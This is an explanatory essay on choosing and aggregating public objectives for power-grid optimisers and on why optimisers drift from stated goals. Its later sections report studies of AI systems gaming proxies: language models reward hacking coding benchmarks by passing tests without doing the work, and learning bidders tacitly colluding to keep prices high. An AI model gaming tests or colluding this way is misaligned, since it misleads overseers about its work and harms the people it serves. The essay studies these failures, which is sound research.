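Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings meets all four conditions. Majority voting still works well when there are only two options, or when the options lie on a line, such as values for a single carbon weight, and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. The theorem does not apply to rules that use more information than rankings, such as how much each person would pay, but these rules need some way to compare one person's dollar or hardship with another's. A software company cannot supply a neutral program for combining rankings, because every such program violates at least one of the conditions.

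Majorities can also contradict themselves about the reasons for a decision. Suppose a panel agrees that the grid should run plant B first if the cleaner air is worth $1,200 an hour and the grid would remain reliable.

| | Worth the money? | Reliable? | Run B first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

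Every member is consistent, yet a majority accepts each reason and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general version: if the questions include two separate claims and their combination, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual answers, treat all members equally, decide each question in the same way from the answers to that question alone, and always give complete and consistent results.

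Panels can avoid this problem by voting only on the reasons and letting the conclusion follow, or by voting only on the conclusion. For infrastructure, voting on reasons seems better, because it allows different people to answer different questions. Engineers can test whether the grid would stay reliable, so the panel could leave that question to them and vote on whether cleaner air is worth the money. If the panel voted yes, the engineers' answer would decide the case, which gives the panel a good reason to want their tests published.

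### Putting residents in the policymaker's position

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to use participatory value evaluation to get usable trade-offs from large numbers of people. Residents go online and see the policy options a government is considering, the effects of each, and a limit such as a fixed budget. They then choose a package of options. In the original version, researchers vary the stated effects at random and fit a statistical model to the choices. If people tend to pick a cleaner project until it costs about $40 more for each tonne of carbon it saves, researchers can use the model to estimate a carbon weight of about $40 per tonne, without participants having to name that figure.

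Mouter, Shortall and colleagues (2021), in *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes*, describe using the method in Utrecht. The Dutch city has to disconnect 110,000 homes from natural gas by 2050 and wanted advice on which districts should go first. In the draft exercise, residents could choose a cheap heating plan and spend the remaining money on other things, such as bike paths. The alderman, the elected official in charge, objected that people would then expect the city to pay for the whole change, and that projects unrelated to heating did not belong in the exercise. The researchers removed the budget choice, which also removed the trade-off they needed to calculate what each plan was worth to the public.

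617 residents divided 100 points among four strategies. They gave an average of 35 points to the one that avoided higher living costs, and about 20 to each of the other three, which offered free choice, the largest cut in emissions or a start in affluent districts. Few wanted only one strategy. The points show that people cared about all four aims, but using the points as weights would be a mistake because they don't measure how many euros anyone would pay to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide.

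Another difficulty is that residents disagreed about the strategy meant to represent fairness. Some saw the change as a burden, so they thought it fair for richer districts to bear it first. Others saw it as a benefit that poorer districts should get first. An optimiser that gave extra weight to "fairness" by starting in rich districts would do the opposite of what the second group wanted.

Many of the critical comments came from residents who rejected the plan to move whole districts off gas but had no way to say so. Civil servants told the researchers that discovering this opposition was among the most important results. They also said that designing the exercise had made them think about trade-offs. Previously, they had tended to list criteria and assume that a plan could meet them all. 45% of participants wanted their advice to count as much as the experts' advice, and 32% wanted the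 experts' advice to count for more.

*Who is listening?* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering seven Dutch consultations on sustainable energy with 28,000 participants in all. Each person moved sliders for options such as wind turbines, insulation and solar roofs, and dials immediately showed the effects. In the national versions, participants could finish only with a plan that met the target of 100% sustainable energy by 2050. The target worked as a constraint, and participants searched by hand, as an optimiser would, for the plan they liked best among those that met it.

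Local and regional participants generally ranked wind and solar installations on open land at or near the bottom of their lists, whereas national participants ranked them in the upper half. In their written reasons, national participants often mentioned security of supply, while local ones wrote more about landscape, nature and the character of their village. The lists of options differed, so the rankings are only roughly comparable. Still, a weight for unspoilt landscape taken from a national sample would probably be too low for the people who would live beside the turbines, and one taken from villages might leave the country short of power.

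Officials also used the results selectively. After the consultation in the municipality of Eemnes, its alderman told regional media that residents did not want wind turbines, a blunter conclusion than the report's. In Wijk bij Duurstede, by contrast, a policymaker learned that outspoken opponents of turbines made up only about a quarter of the population. Most of the evidence on the method comes from its developers, several of whom also work for Populytics, a company that runs such consultations. Independent trials would therefore be useful.

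Residents can write the options as well as choose among them. *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020) describes a consultation in the Dutch province of Friesland. A small group of residents first drafted the policies freely. After 1,376 people had responded online, a citizens' forum turned the results into recommendations, which the municipal council approved unanimously. According to TU Delft, most participants did not want their area to become an energy supplier for the rest of the country.

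### Letting models of people vote

An optimiser may have to make thousands of choices that no panel has time to consider. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this in *WeBuildAI* by building a small model of each person's judgement and using the models to vote. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide which organisation receives each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves volunteers' time, but one further away may serve people in greater need.

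About two dozen people took part, including staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. A participant could build a model by comparing pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, need and recent deliveries. A program then found the weights that best predicted the participant's choices. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients. The program combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives the most points to the top place, one fewer to the next and so on. Staff see the recommendations with an explanation and make the decision.

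On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and building them revealed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have affected the beliefs they expressed. The study shows that the method can work in a small organisation whose members largely share a purpose. A utility's customers have less in common, and a bad recommendation about a power cut could do more harm than one that leads to a long drive to deliver food.

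The Borda rule does not meet Arrow's condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose there are three power plans, called cheap, clean and firm. Three models rank them cheap, clean, firm, and two rank them clean, firm, cheap. With two points for first place and one for second, clean gets 7 points, cheap 6 and firm 2. If someone removes the firm plan, which was nobody's first choice, cheap beats clean by three votes to two. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has some control over the result, even if every voter is honest.

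Developers of language models have run into the same problem because they often train a reward from many people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when people differ in ways the data don't record, the usual training method in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda rule. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that common methods of this kind can rank one option above another even when every person prefers the other. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued the same year that developers should choose their rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. A utility that trained a controller on its customers' comparisons would also be adopting a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it.

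A deeper objection is that people can only choose between the options they are given. Robertson and colleagues conducted 27 interviews about school assignment in two neighbouring US districts, where families rank schools and an algorithm allocates places. They found that how families could state their preferences determined what they could contribute. A parent can rank the local schools but can't use the list to say that all of them need more money. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues that relying on individual preferences may even hold back social justice. Similarly, customers who compare two repair sequences after a storm can't use that comparison to tell the utility to hire a second crew.

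Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, add that there may be no settled preference to find. They distinguish uncertainty about a standard, which a system could reduce by learning more, from cases in which people have not yet agreed on a standard. More data doesn't help in those cases, and the people affected have to work one out together. The Texas polls partly support this. Many customers became willing to pay for energy efficiency only after they had discussed it, so more telephone interviews would only have measured their earlier answers more precisely.

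### The American kidney formula

In the United States, far more patients need a kidney from a deceased donor than can get one, so the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, uses a formula to rank patients for each available kidney. Americans have argued about this formula's weights for longer than about those of almost any other life-and-death formula. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows a revision of the formula that took about ten years and went through public meetings, published simulations and several rejected drafts. Schold and Reese describe the two main aims of kidney allocation as utility, meaning the most benefit from scarce organs, and equity.

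Early proposals gave much more weight to the years of life a patient would gain from a transplant. Supporters of one draft estimated that it would add 15,223 years of life across each year's transplants. But younger patients generally gain more years, so older patients would have waited longer, which critics called age discrimination.

*Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality* traces how evidence and concerns about equity affected the system that OPTN finally introduced in 2014. That system made much narrower use of expected survival, offering the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adult patients whom doctors expected to live longest with a transplant. Other patients moved up the list mainly through points, including one for each year of waiting. A patient whose immune system would reject almost every available kidney got about 202 points,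 equal to two centuries of waiting, so this weight worked in practice as a strict priority.

The compromise restricted where the disputed aim could apply rather than setting a number halfway between the two sides. Expected survival mattered a great deal for some kidneys and hardly at all for most. A grid operator could do something similar by using cost to decide dispatch in ordinary hours but not to choose whose power to cut in an emergency. Reaching the agreement took years of work, according to Robinson's history, and transplant professionals did most of the drafting.

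OPTN has since tried to collect weights more directly. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 431 people compared pairs of patients, such as one who can no longer have dialysis and one who has waited 10 to 15 years. They rated how much more important one was than the other on a scale from 1 to 9. The analytic hierarchy process treats these ratings as ratios and converts them into weights.

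Suppose someone rates urgency three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as distance. Urgency should then be six times as important as distance, which gives weights of 67% for urgency, 22% for waiting time and 11% for distance. If the person instead rates urgency four times as important as distance, the answers conflict, and the method produces compromise weights of about 62%, 24% and 14%.

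Participants ranked medical urgency highest and a short distance from the donor lowest. But 65% of them worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients, and 1% were in the category for the general public and others. OPTN also calculated a version that counted all six groups equally. This corrected the imbalance but gave about four people in the public category as much influence as about 280 hospital staff. Larkin warns the committee that the exercise is not a public opinion survey.

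The answers also depended on the details of the comparison. Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers changed the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away. Distance matters more when the other patient is a long flight away than when they are an hour's drive away, so a weight for "distance" means little unless people know the range it covers. The same applies to asking whether reliability matters more than cost, because the answer should be very different for a minute without power than for a week.

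A public body should also keep some public preferences out of the formula. O'Dell and colleagues (2019), in *Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation*, found strong support for favouring US citizens or residents and for keeping organs local, and proposed a way to add such preferences to the score that ranks liver patients. A majority of a utility's customers might likewise want to restore power to homeowners before tenants. Legal rights and equal-treatment rules should therefore be constraints that the public's weights can't override. Organisers should tell members of a deliberating group at the beginning that these constraints limit what they may decide.

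### A menu of achievable plans

Asking people for weights forces them to guess what the weights will do. An alternative is to run the optimiser many times beforehand and show people the plans it can actually produce. For the two plants, suppose they serve 100,000 households that share the extra cost equally, and that every hour of the year is like this one. The menu might then be:

| Plan | Plant A | Plant B | CO₂ per hour | Extra cost per household per year |
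|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 MW | 20 MW | 88 tonnes | $0 |
| 2 | 60 MW | 40 MW | 76 tonnes | $35 |
| 3 | 40 MW | 60 MW | 64 tonnes | $70 |
| 4 | 20 MW | 80 MW | 52 tonnes | $105 |

Each plan is the cheapest way to reach its level of emissions. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier, because no other plan does better on one aim without doing worse on another. People can decide whether cutting emissions by 12 tonnes an hour is worth $35 a year without knowing what an objective function is. If a panel picks plan 3, engineers can enter a limit of 64 tonnes instead of looking for a weight, since no weight would have produced that plan. The plans also lie on a line, so people's preferences are less likely to form a cycle.

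Australian researchers have built something close to such a menu for neighbourhood batteries. *Algorithms are driving the digitisation of our energy system* describes how they interviewed residents and energy experts, then wrote six algorithms to charge and discharge a battery. One minimises carbon emissions, another stores as much local solar power as possible, and a third follows a fixed daily timetable. The timetable makes less money, but anyone can understand it, and some residents worried that energy companies would manipulate a more complicated system. The researchers found that some values conflict whatever the design, and that it is much easier to write an algorithm for revenue than for people's control over their own energy. They expect this to bias designs towards whatever is easy to measure.

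The people who draw up a menu can bias the choice. People often choose a middle option because it is in the middle, so adding a very expensive fifth plan could make plan 3 more popular. A menu also can't cover every combination, since four levels for each of five aims would give 1,024, and a panel can perhaps compare ten. The Dutch sliders get around this by letting each person explore, but organisers then have to combine thousands of different plans.

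The menu also describes a typical hour. The panel chose 64 tonnes with that hour in mind, but a rigid limit at that level would cause a blackout when demand was 150 MW. Organisers could show how the same plans would perform on a hot evening or after a plant failure, and ask which aim the system should relax.

### Could a public set the objective for a whole economy?

These methods deal with a city's heating, a list of patients or a few power plants. In the twentieth century, some socialists hoped to plan a whole economy by optimisation, and their critics made the strongest arguments against the idea that a public can supply a single objective.

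The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent linear programming, the kind of optimisation used in the two-plant example, and wanted to use it for national planning. Shalizi argues that any such plan needs relative values for every product before the calculation can begin. Kantorovich partly avoided this by assuming that planners knew the proportions they wanted, such as three nappies for every towel, and only had to produce as much as possible in those proportions. But someone still has to choose the proportions, because optimisation can't determine its own objective.

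The size of the calculation is a separate difficulty. By one estimate, the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. Products have to be where people need them, so a plan must set a quantity of each product for each place. For 1,000 places, that makes 12 billion quantities. With the best general methods, the time needed grows roughly as the number of quantities to the power 3.5, so a thousand times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second. At that speed, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

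Faster computers would not remove Shalizi's political objection. Citizens disagree about what matters, and no voter could judge a plan with billions of entries. They could vote on summaries, such as more housing and less steel, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which also involve values. Even a plan that everyone supported might disappoint people once they lived with it, so they would need a way to correct it. Shalizi thinks markets provide feedback for such corrections, though he also criticises them for counting the wishes of the rich more than the needs of the poor.

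The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of what a planner would need to know concerns particular circumstances, such as a half-empty lorry or a machine that is idle on Tuesdays. This knowledge is spread among millions of people, who may not be able to put it into a report, and it changes constantly. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without having to know why. If people discover what they want only when they face real prices and choices, a deliberating assembly can't report it in advance, even with unlimited computing power.

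Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, answered part of this in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They argued that planners do not need to solve the most general form of the problem, because most products use only a few others as direct inputs, which lets a computer reach a good approximation much faster. Citizens would vote on large questions, such as how much to spend on health, rather than supply a complete set of values, and people chosen by lot would fill many public offices. For consumer goods, people would spend credits earned by working. If a product sold out at a price above the labour it took to make, planners would order more of it.

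Because shoppers would keep revising the objective, this is a good reply to the claim that it must be complete before planning starts. It is a weaker reply to Hayek, because purchases show which shoes people want, but not the ideas that a workshop never reported or the new product that nobody has proposed. It also still relies on a market, or something much like one, for part of the planning.

Aaron Benanav, a historian of economic thought and work, rejects the search for one objective. In *Beyond Capitalism*, a two-part essay published in New Left Review in 2025, he proposes an economy in which people decide on investment by publicly weighing many criteria, such as efficiency, good work and the environment. Software can show the consequences of each proposal, but it doesn't reduce them to a single score, so people don't need to agree on an exchange rate between, say, carbon and leisure for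 all cases. Investment boards would still have to make trade-offs, and different boards could value the same tonne of carbon very differently. Arrow's theorem applies to a board that combines its members' rankings, as it does to an electorate.

Benanav's approach seems to suit decisions about whether to build a power line better than decisions about how to run it. A board can debate a new line for a year without calculating a score, but a dispatch program has to choose again within five minutes, and each choice implies how much of one aim is worth giving up for another. The software needs a value for that trade-off to run, even if the people in charge never state one.

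The objections to planning an economy apply only partly to a single grid. Operators already solve their dispatch problems every five minutes, so size is no longer decisive. The grid delivers one product in standard units, and a panel might have to consider five or six aims rather than value 12 million goods. Shalizi accepts that planning works within limited domains. He attributes this to profit, which gives firms an objective that is "both unambiguous and blinkered". A public that adds clean air and fair treatment to a grid's objective loses some of that simplicity, so it should add few aims and state each one precisely.

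Hayek's point still applies strongly to customers. A bakery knows that losing power at four in the morning would ruin the day's bread, but an average value of lost load doesn't reflect this. Utilities can learn some of this by offering lower prices to customers who agree to switch off when asked, so that each customer decides what an hour of power is worth. But a poor household may accept the discount because it needs the money, even though it would suffer more than a rich one from losing power. Prices therefore can't replace the public's judgement about who deserves protection.

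Shalizi's worry about details also applies to a grid. Suppose the panel chooses plan 3, which has a limit of 64 tonnes. Engineers still have to decide whether the limit applies to each hour or to the average over a year. With a yearly average, plant A could run hard on winter evenings, when smoke lingers over the houses next to it, and run less in spring. The total would still meet the panel's limit, but any members who lived downwind might object.

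## Why an optimiser can depart from the stated goal

Even if the panel and the engineers agree on how to average the 64-tonne limit and the software never breaks it, the grid can still run in a way the panel would have rejected. The formula may leave out something people care about, or use a measure that stops reflecting what it was chosen to represent. The data may be wrong, the weather may be unlike anything in the training data, or the goal may be out of date. Several optimisers that each work as intended can also together produce a result that none of their owners chose.

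### An aim missing from the formula

An optimiser will give up anything that its formula and constraints leave out if doing so improves its score, as in the factory example with the solvent vapour. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much can be lost this way.

In their model, a person values *n* attributes of the world, and more of any one is always better. A robot works for this person, but its formula mentions only *m* of the attributes, with *m* smaller than *n*:

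- The person wants *U*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) to be high.
- The robot maximises *P*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ).
- Resources are limited: *C*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≤ 0, where raising any attribute uses more of them.
- No attribute *i* can fall below its own minimum, *b*ᵢ.

The robot raises its score step by step until it is as close as possible to the best available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the formula is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the formula. Its score would rise, so the process could not have settled.

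This example applies the numbers from one about online content to an invented utility. The utility scores itself on low bills, quick repairs, line upkeep and help for frail customers, and the public values the sum of the four scores. Because money and staff are limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The formula given to the optimiser includes only the scores for bills and repairs.

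| Stage | Bills and repairs (each) | Upkeep and help (each) | Score in the formula | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The software helps the public at first, because bills and repairs were in a bad state. Later, its score keeps rising while the public becomes worse off. A pilot project that stopped midway, before this decline, would have looked like a complete success.

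Reaching the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation is certain to leave the person arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each extra unit of something brings less benefit or takes more to produce than the last. The minimum of a missing attribute must also be low enough. This second condition is useful for infrastructure because a constraint raises the minimum. If the invented utility required upkeep and help each to stay at 4 or above, the software would stop with a public value of about 19.7, close to the best possible. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and aims that are hard to measure, such as people's control over their own energy, are also hard to protect with a limit.

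One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot hold every missing attribute at its present level. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, because nothing else the person values has changed. This is hard when nobody has a full list of what to hold constant. It can also block useful changes. The invented utility company starts with all its resources in use, so it could not improve bills or repairs without taking resources from upkeep or help.

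The other remedy is to let people revise the formula regularly, which guarantees improvement only under certain conditions. The robot must not waste resources, so it gives up a missing attribute only to gain on one in the formula. At each revision, the formula must contain the attributes where a little more would do people the most good for the resources used. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to revise the formula in time, and it must not hinder them. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. In the table, bills and repairs are the right aims to include until all four scores reach 5, and then someone has to step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state, but this requires the demanding assumptions of both.

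The speed condition may be the hardest to meet on a grid, because dispatch software acts every few minutes while a regulator can take most of a year to change a rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this model among several works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises. In the table, such a limit would mean stopping near the middle row, but a utility that measured only bills and repairs could not tell when it had reached that row.

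### A measure that stops working

Including an aim in the formula doesn't help if the proxy used to measure it stops tracking the aim. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

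In the regressional kind, the option with the best score is usually one that measurement error has made look better than it is. Suppose ten repair plans would each cost €100,000, and the estimates are typically off by €10,000 in either direction. On average, the lowest estimate will be about €15,000 too low. This happens with any imperfect measure, and the gap grows with the number of plans the software compares.

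The extremal kind occurs when a high or low score takes the system into conditions where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. A utility using such a gauge to decide when to shut off lines would underestimate the danger in the worst storms.

In the causal kind of failure, acting on the system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Wind turbines slow the wind, so a wind survey taken before construction can overstate how much power a large wind farm will produce. Someone can also change the measure directly without advancing the goal.

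The adversarial kind involves other people with their own aims. Some grid operators pay a factory to take less power from the grid than a baseline calculated from its recent use. The factory can earn more by taking extra power while the operator measures the baseline. In 2013 a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, settled with federal regulators who had accused it of doing this by running its own generator less than usual.

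Pursuing a flawed measure too far can be useless or harmful. Which of the two happens depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). For example, a utility might replace the transformers with the highest temperature readings. If every sensor is off by a degree or two, the highest readings still mostly come from hot transformers. If a few broken sensors read 200 degrees too high, their transformers fill the top of the list, and the utility spends its budget replacing healthy equipment.

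### The outage index

The standard index for the length of power cuts in North America is the system average interruption duration index:

index = (sum of customers affected × minutes without power) ÷ customers served

The reliability measure counts only interruptions longer than five minutes, because counting shorter ones as failures would discourage a useful practice. When a branch brushes a power line, an automatic switch can open, let the fault clear and close again within seconds, which saves sending out a crew.

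In a hypothetical case, a controller has to cut power to 1,000 customers for an hour in total, and its objective is to minimise the index.

| Plan | Minutes without power | Index | Time lost by a machine that takes 20 minutes to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 60-minute cut | 60 | 60 | 80 minutes |
| Fifteen 4-minute cuts, spread over a day | 60 | 0 | 360 minutes |

The controller would choose the fifteen short cuts, and would even choose thirty of them, totalling two hours without power, over a single six-minute cut. Some households might agree with the first choice, since food stays frozen through a short cut, but a small factory would not. The people who set the objective had not considered which would be preferable.

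The index works reasonably well when weather and faults determine how long cuts last, because a circuit in poor condition tends to have both long and brief ones. That link no longer holds when a controller can choose the length. Engineers could repair the formula by adding a penalty for each brief cut. If the penalty were more than four minutes per cut, the single long cut would score better. A panel could help choose the penalty by saying how many brief cuts are as bad as an hour without power.

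### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Let *J*₁(π) be how well a policy π does by the true reward and *J*₂(π) how well it does by the proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

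*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π improves the score but makes the real result worse. The two plans for cutting power at the factory with the slow machine are such a pair.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no plan can score higher than another while doing less good. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which would do more good. A reward that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If it treats the rooms as equal when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, no harm follows, because any two rooms are worth more than one. If the last room is really worth 3, cleaning the other two scores higher than cleaning that room alone but is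 worth only 2.5.

These examples have only eight plans. If the robot may also choose among plans at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward rates every policy the same. But with a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. This favours giving a public panel a short menu. For the four carbon plans in the earlier example, an engineer could check whether the software's score reverses the panel's ranking of any of the six pairs.

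Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to move from the better policy to the worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than an existing baseline policy. A utility could apply this standard by comparing a new controller with the way it runs the grid today, provided it measures more than the score used to train the controller. It should also keep checking, because in some experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a long time before the true reward suddenly collapsed.

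### Does better AI hack more?

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that this might change. Newer language models find ways to pass tests without doing the work, but how often they do so has not risen or fallen steadily.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined models' apparent passes on 49 programming tasks. The share that involved reward hacking rose from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later model Fable 5, then fell with the next releases, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The tests did not control for access to the internet or to a project's past versions, where an agent might find the answer.

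Other tests are more favourable to capable models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared programs on tests the agent could see and tests it could not. Almost all models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two sets of scores, but all still had one. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hacking rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found a falling rate among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

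One reading of these results is that a more capable model understands more of what people meant and is also better at finding a shortcut if the test leaves one open. Developers' training affects which of these it does. None of these models was controlling a power plant, so the rates don't carry over to infrastructure. The loophole in the 2026 grid contest is a closer case, although the engineers found that shortcut themselves and wrote it into the controller.

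### Wrong data

An optimiser looks for whatever appears cheap or available, so errors in its input data don't simply cancel out. In the two-plant grid, the line from the cheap plant can carry only 70 MW. If the database lists the limit as 60 MW, the software uses more of the expensive plant and wastes $200 an hour. If the database lists 80 MW, the software sends 80 MW and overloads the line. On a grid with hundreds of lines, some listed limits will be too high and others too low, and the search for the lowest cost will favour routes whose listed limits are too high.

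Some information never reaches the software. Xiao and colleagues distinguish things that nobody measures, details too fine for the sensors, and patterns that data processing exaggerates or suppresses. They argue that a better model can't fully recover what the measurements have lost. If two situations produce identical readings, a controller has to treat them the same way, even if one is harmless and the other is the start of a fire.

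### Conditions unlike the training data

A learned controller or forecaster is most reliable in conditions like those it was trained on. In another invented example, a region uses 50 GW of electricity at 0°C and 1 GW more for each degree below that. Below −10°C, heat pumps work less well and electric heaters take over, so each further degree adds 2 GW. A forecaster trained only on winters that stayed above −10°C would predict 65 GW at −15°C. Actual demand would be 70 GW, leaving the operator short by 5 GW, the output of several large power plants.

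RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster for this reason. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 blackout that affected more than 50 million people as a sign of how fragile automatic control can be during rare disturbances. This description fits the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April, which official investigators attributed mainly to poor voltage control. The blackout is therefore weak evidence about learned controllers in particular. Conventional equipment with fixed settings can also meet conditions its designers did not plan for.

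Training can also produce the right actions for the wrong reason. If electricity was always cheapest at noon in the simulator, a battery controller may learn to charge at noon rather than when power is cheap. Both habits earn the same reward until a week of heavy cloud raises the noon price. More training on sunny days would not reveal the difference, but a test with altered prices would.

### A goal that has gone out of date

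An objective that was right when people chose it can become wrong. For decades, European utilities encouraged households to heat water at night, when demand was low and large power plants had spare capacity. Solar panels have since made early afternoon the cheapest and cleanest time on many days. France began moving some of its off-peak hours to the afternoon in November 2025. A controller whose objective was to move demand into the night would have kept doing so and scored just as well as before.

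This problem is easy to miss because the system's records look normal. The limit of 64 tonnes an hour could become outdated in the same way if a third, cleaner plant opened. The software would still stay within the limit, but the panel might now choose 40 tonnes at little extra cost. A review date would help, as would recalculating the menu of plans whenever the grid changes substantially.

### Many operators with AI

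The discussion so far has covered one optimiser with one objective, but a real grid has many owners, each with their own software. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) reports RAND simulations in which performance slipped as more grid operators had AI. It is a working paper and has not been through formal peer review.

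The model is a game between companies that generate power and companies that supply it to customers. Each company earns a payoff from its own business, but all of them suffer a large penalty if total production and consumption don't match. Companies take turns to change their plans. The chance that a company picks action *a* is proportional to exp(*T*·*u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is its payoff from that action. Companies usually choose actions with high payoffs but occasionally make mistakes, which become rarer as *T* increases.

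In the main experiment, companies with AI could choose any possible action, while the others could make only small changes to their current plan. Tapia and colleagues varied the number of companies with AI from one to twelve of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each case. With a few such companies, the system approached its best level and ended with a welfare score of roughly −15,000, on a scale where the best possible score was near zero. With ten or twelve of each type, it got there faster, but more of the runs then fell towards a much worse state, with a score of about −4.5 million.

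The companies with AI could make large mistakes because they had such a wide choice of moves. A sudden large change in one company's output was often more than the next company could correct, and that company might then make a mistake of its own. Companies without AI acted as a buffer, since their mistakes were small. When the researchers restricted the companies with AI to small moves as well, the system became stable at about −970,000, which is much better than the collapse but worse than the result with only a few AI users.

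The experiment is weaker evidence about AI than RAND's public summary suggests. Tapia and colleagues also modelled AI as faster decisions, more reliable communications and fewer mistakes, and none of these caused the decline. Some runs collapsed even in their version of the original model, which has no AI companies but lets every company choose any action. The cause seems to be the freedom to make large moves, combined with occasional errors. Real AI might add to that freedom or reduce the errors. The model also can't represent an overloaded line or a spreading blackout, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study they based it on. They recommend limiting what AI may do in critical positions and keeping human oversight.

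### Bidders that learn to keep prices high

Plant owners want profit, and market competition is supposed to turn that motive into cheap electricity. This fails if competitors keep their prices high together. They normally need an illegal agreement to do so. When they manage it without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing algorithms could learn to collude in this way by trial and error in a simulated market, without communicating.

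*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tests the idea on a small simulated grid. Four power plants learned to bid over 100,000 rounds. Each saw its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the others' bids. The researchers varied demand, the cost differences between plants, and whether power lines had limits, across 18 settings.

Prices rose well above the competitive level mainly when the power lines had capacity limits. That alone doesn't prove collusion, because when the line into a town is full, a plant inside the town can charge more whatever its competitors do. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three of the more suspicious settings for further tests. They forced one bidder to compete aggressively and checked whether the others punished it by lowering their own bids and then returned to high ones. They retrained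 the bidders with little memory and little weight on future profit. They also let bidders repeatedly take the highest immediate profit, to see whether everyone ended up earning less.

In two settings, the results fitted tacit collusion. The other bidders punished the one that deviated and then resumed cooperating with it, while bidders without memory did not behave this way. In the third setting, congested power lines better explained the high prices. Even in the first two, bids often stayed high when the bidders had no memory, so congestion was part of the cause there too. A regulator who saw only the prices could not have told these cases apart.

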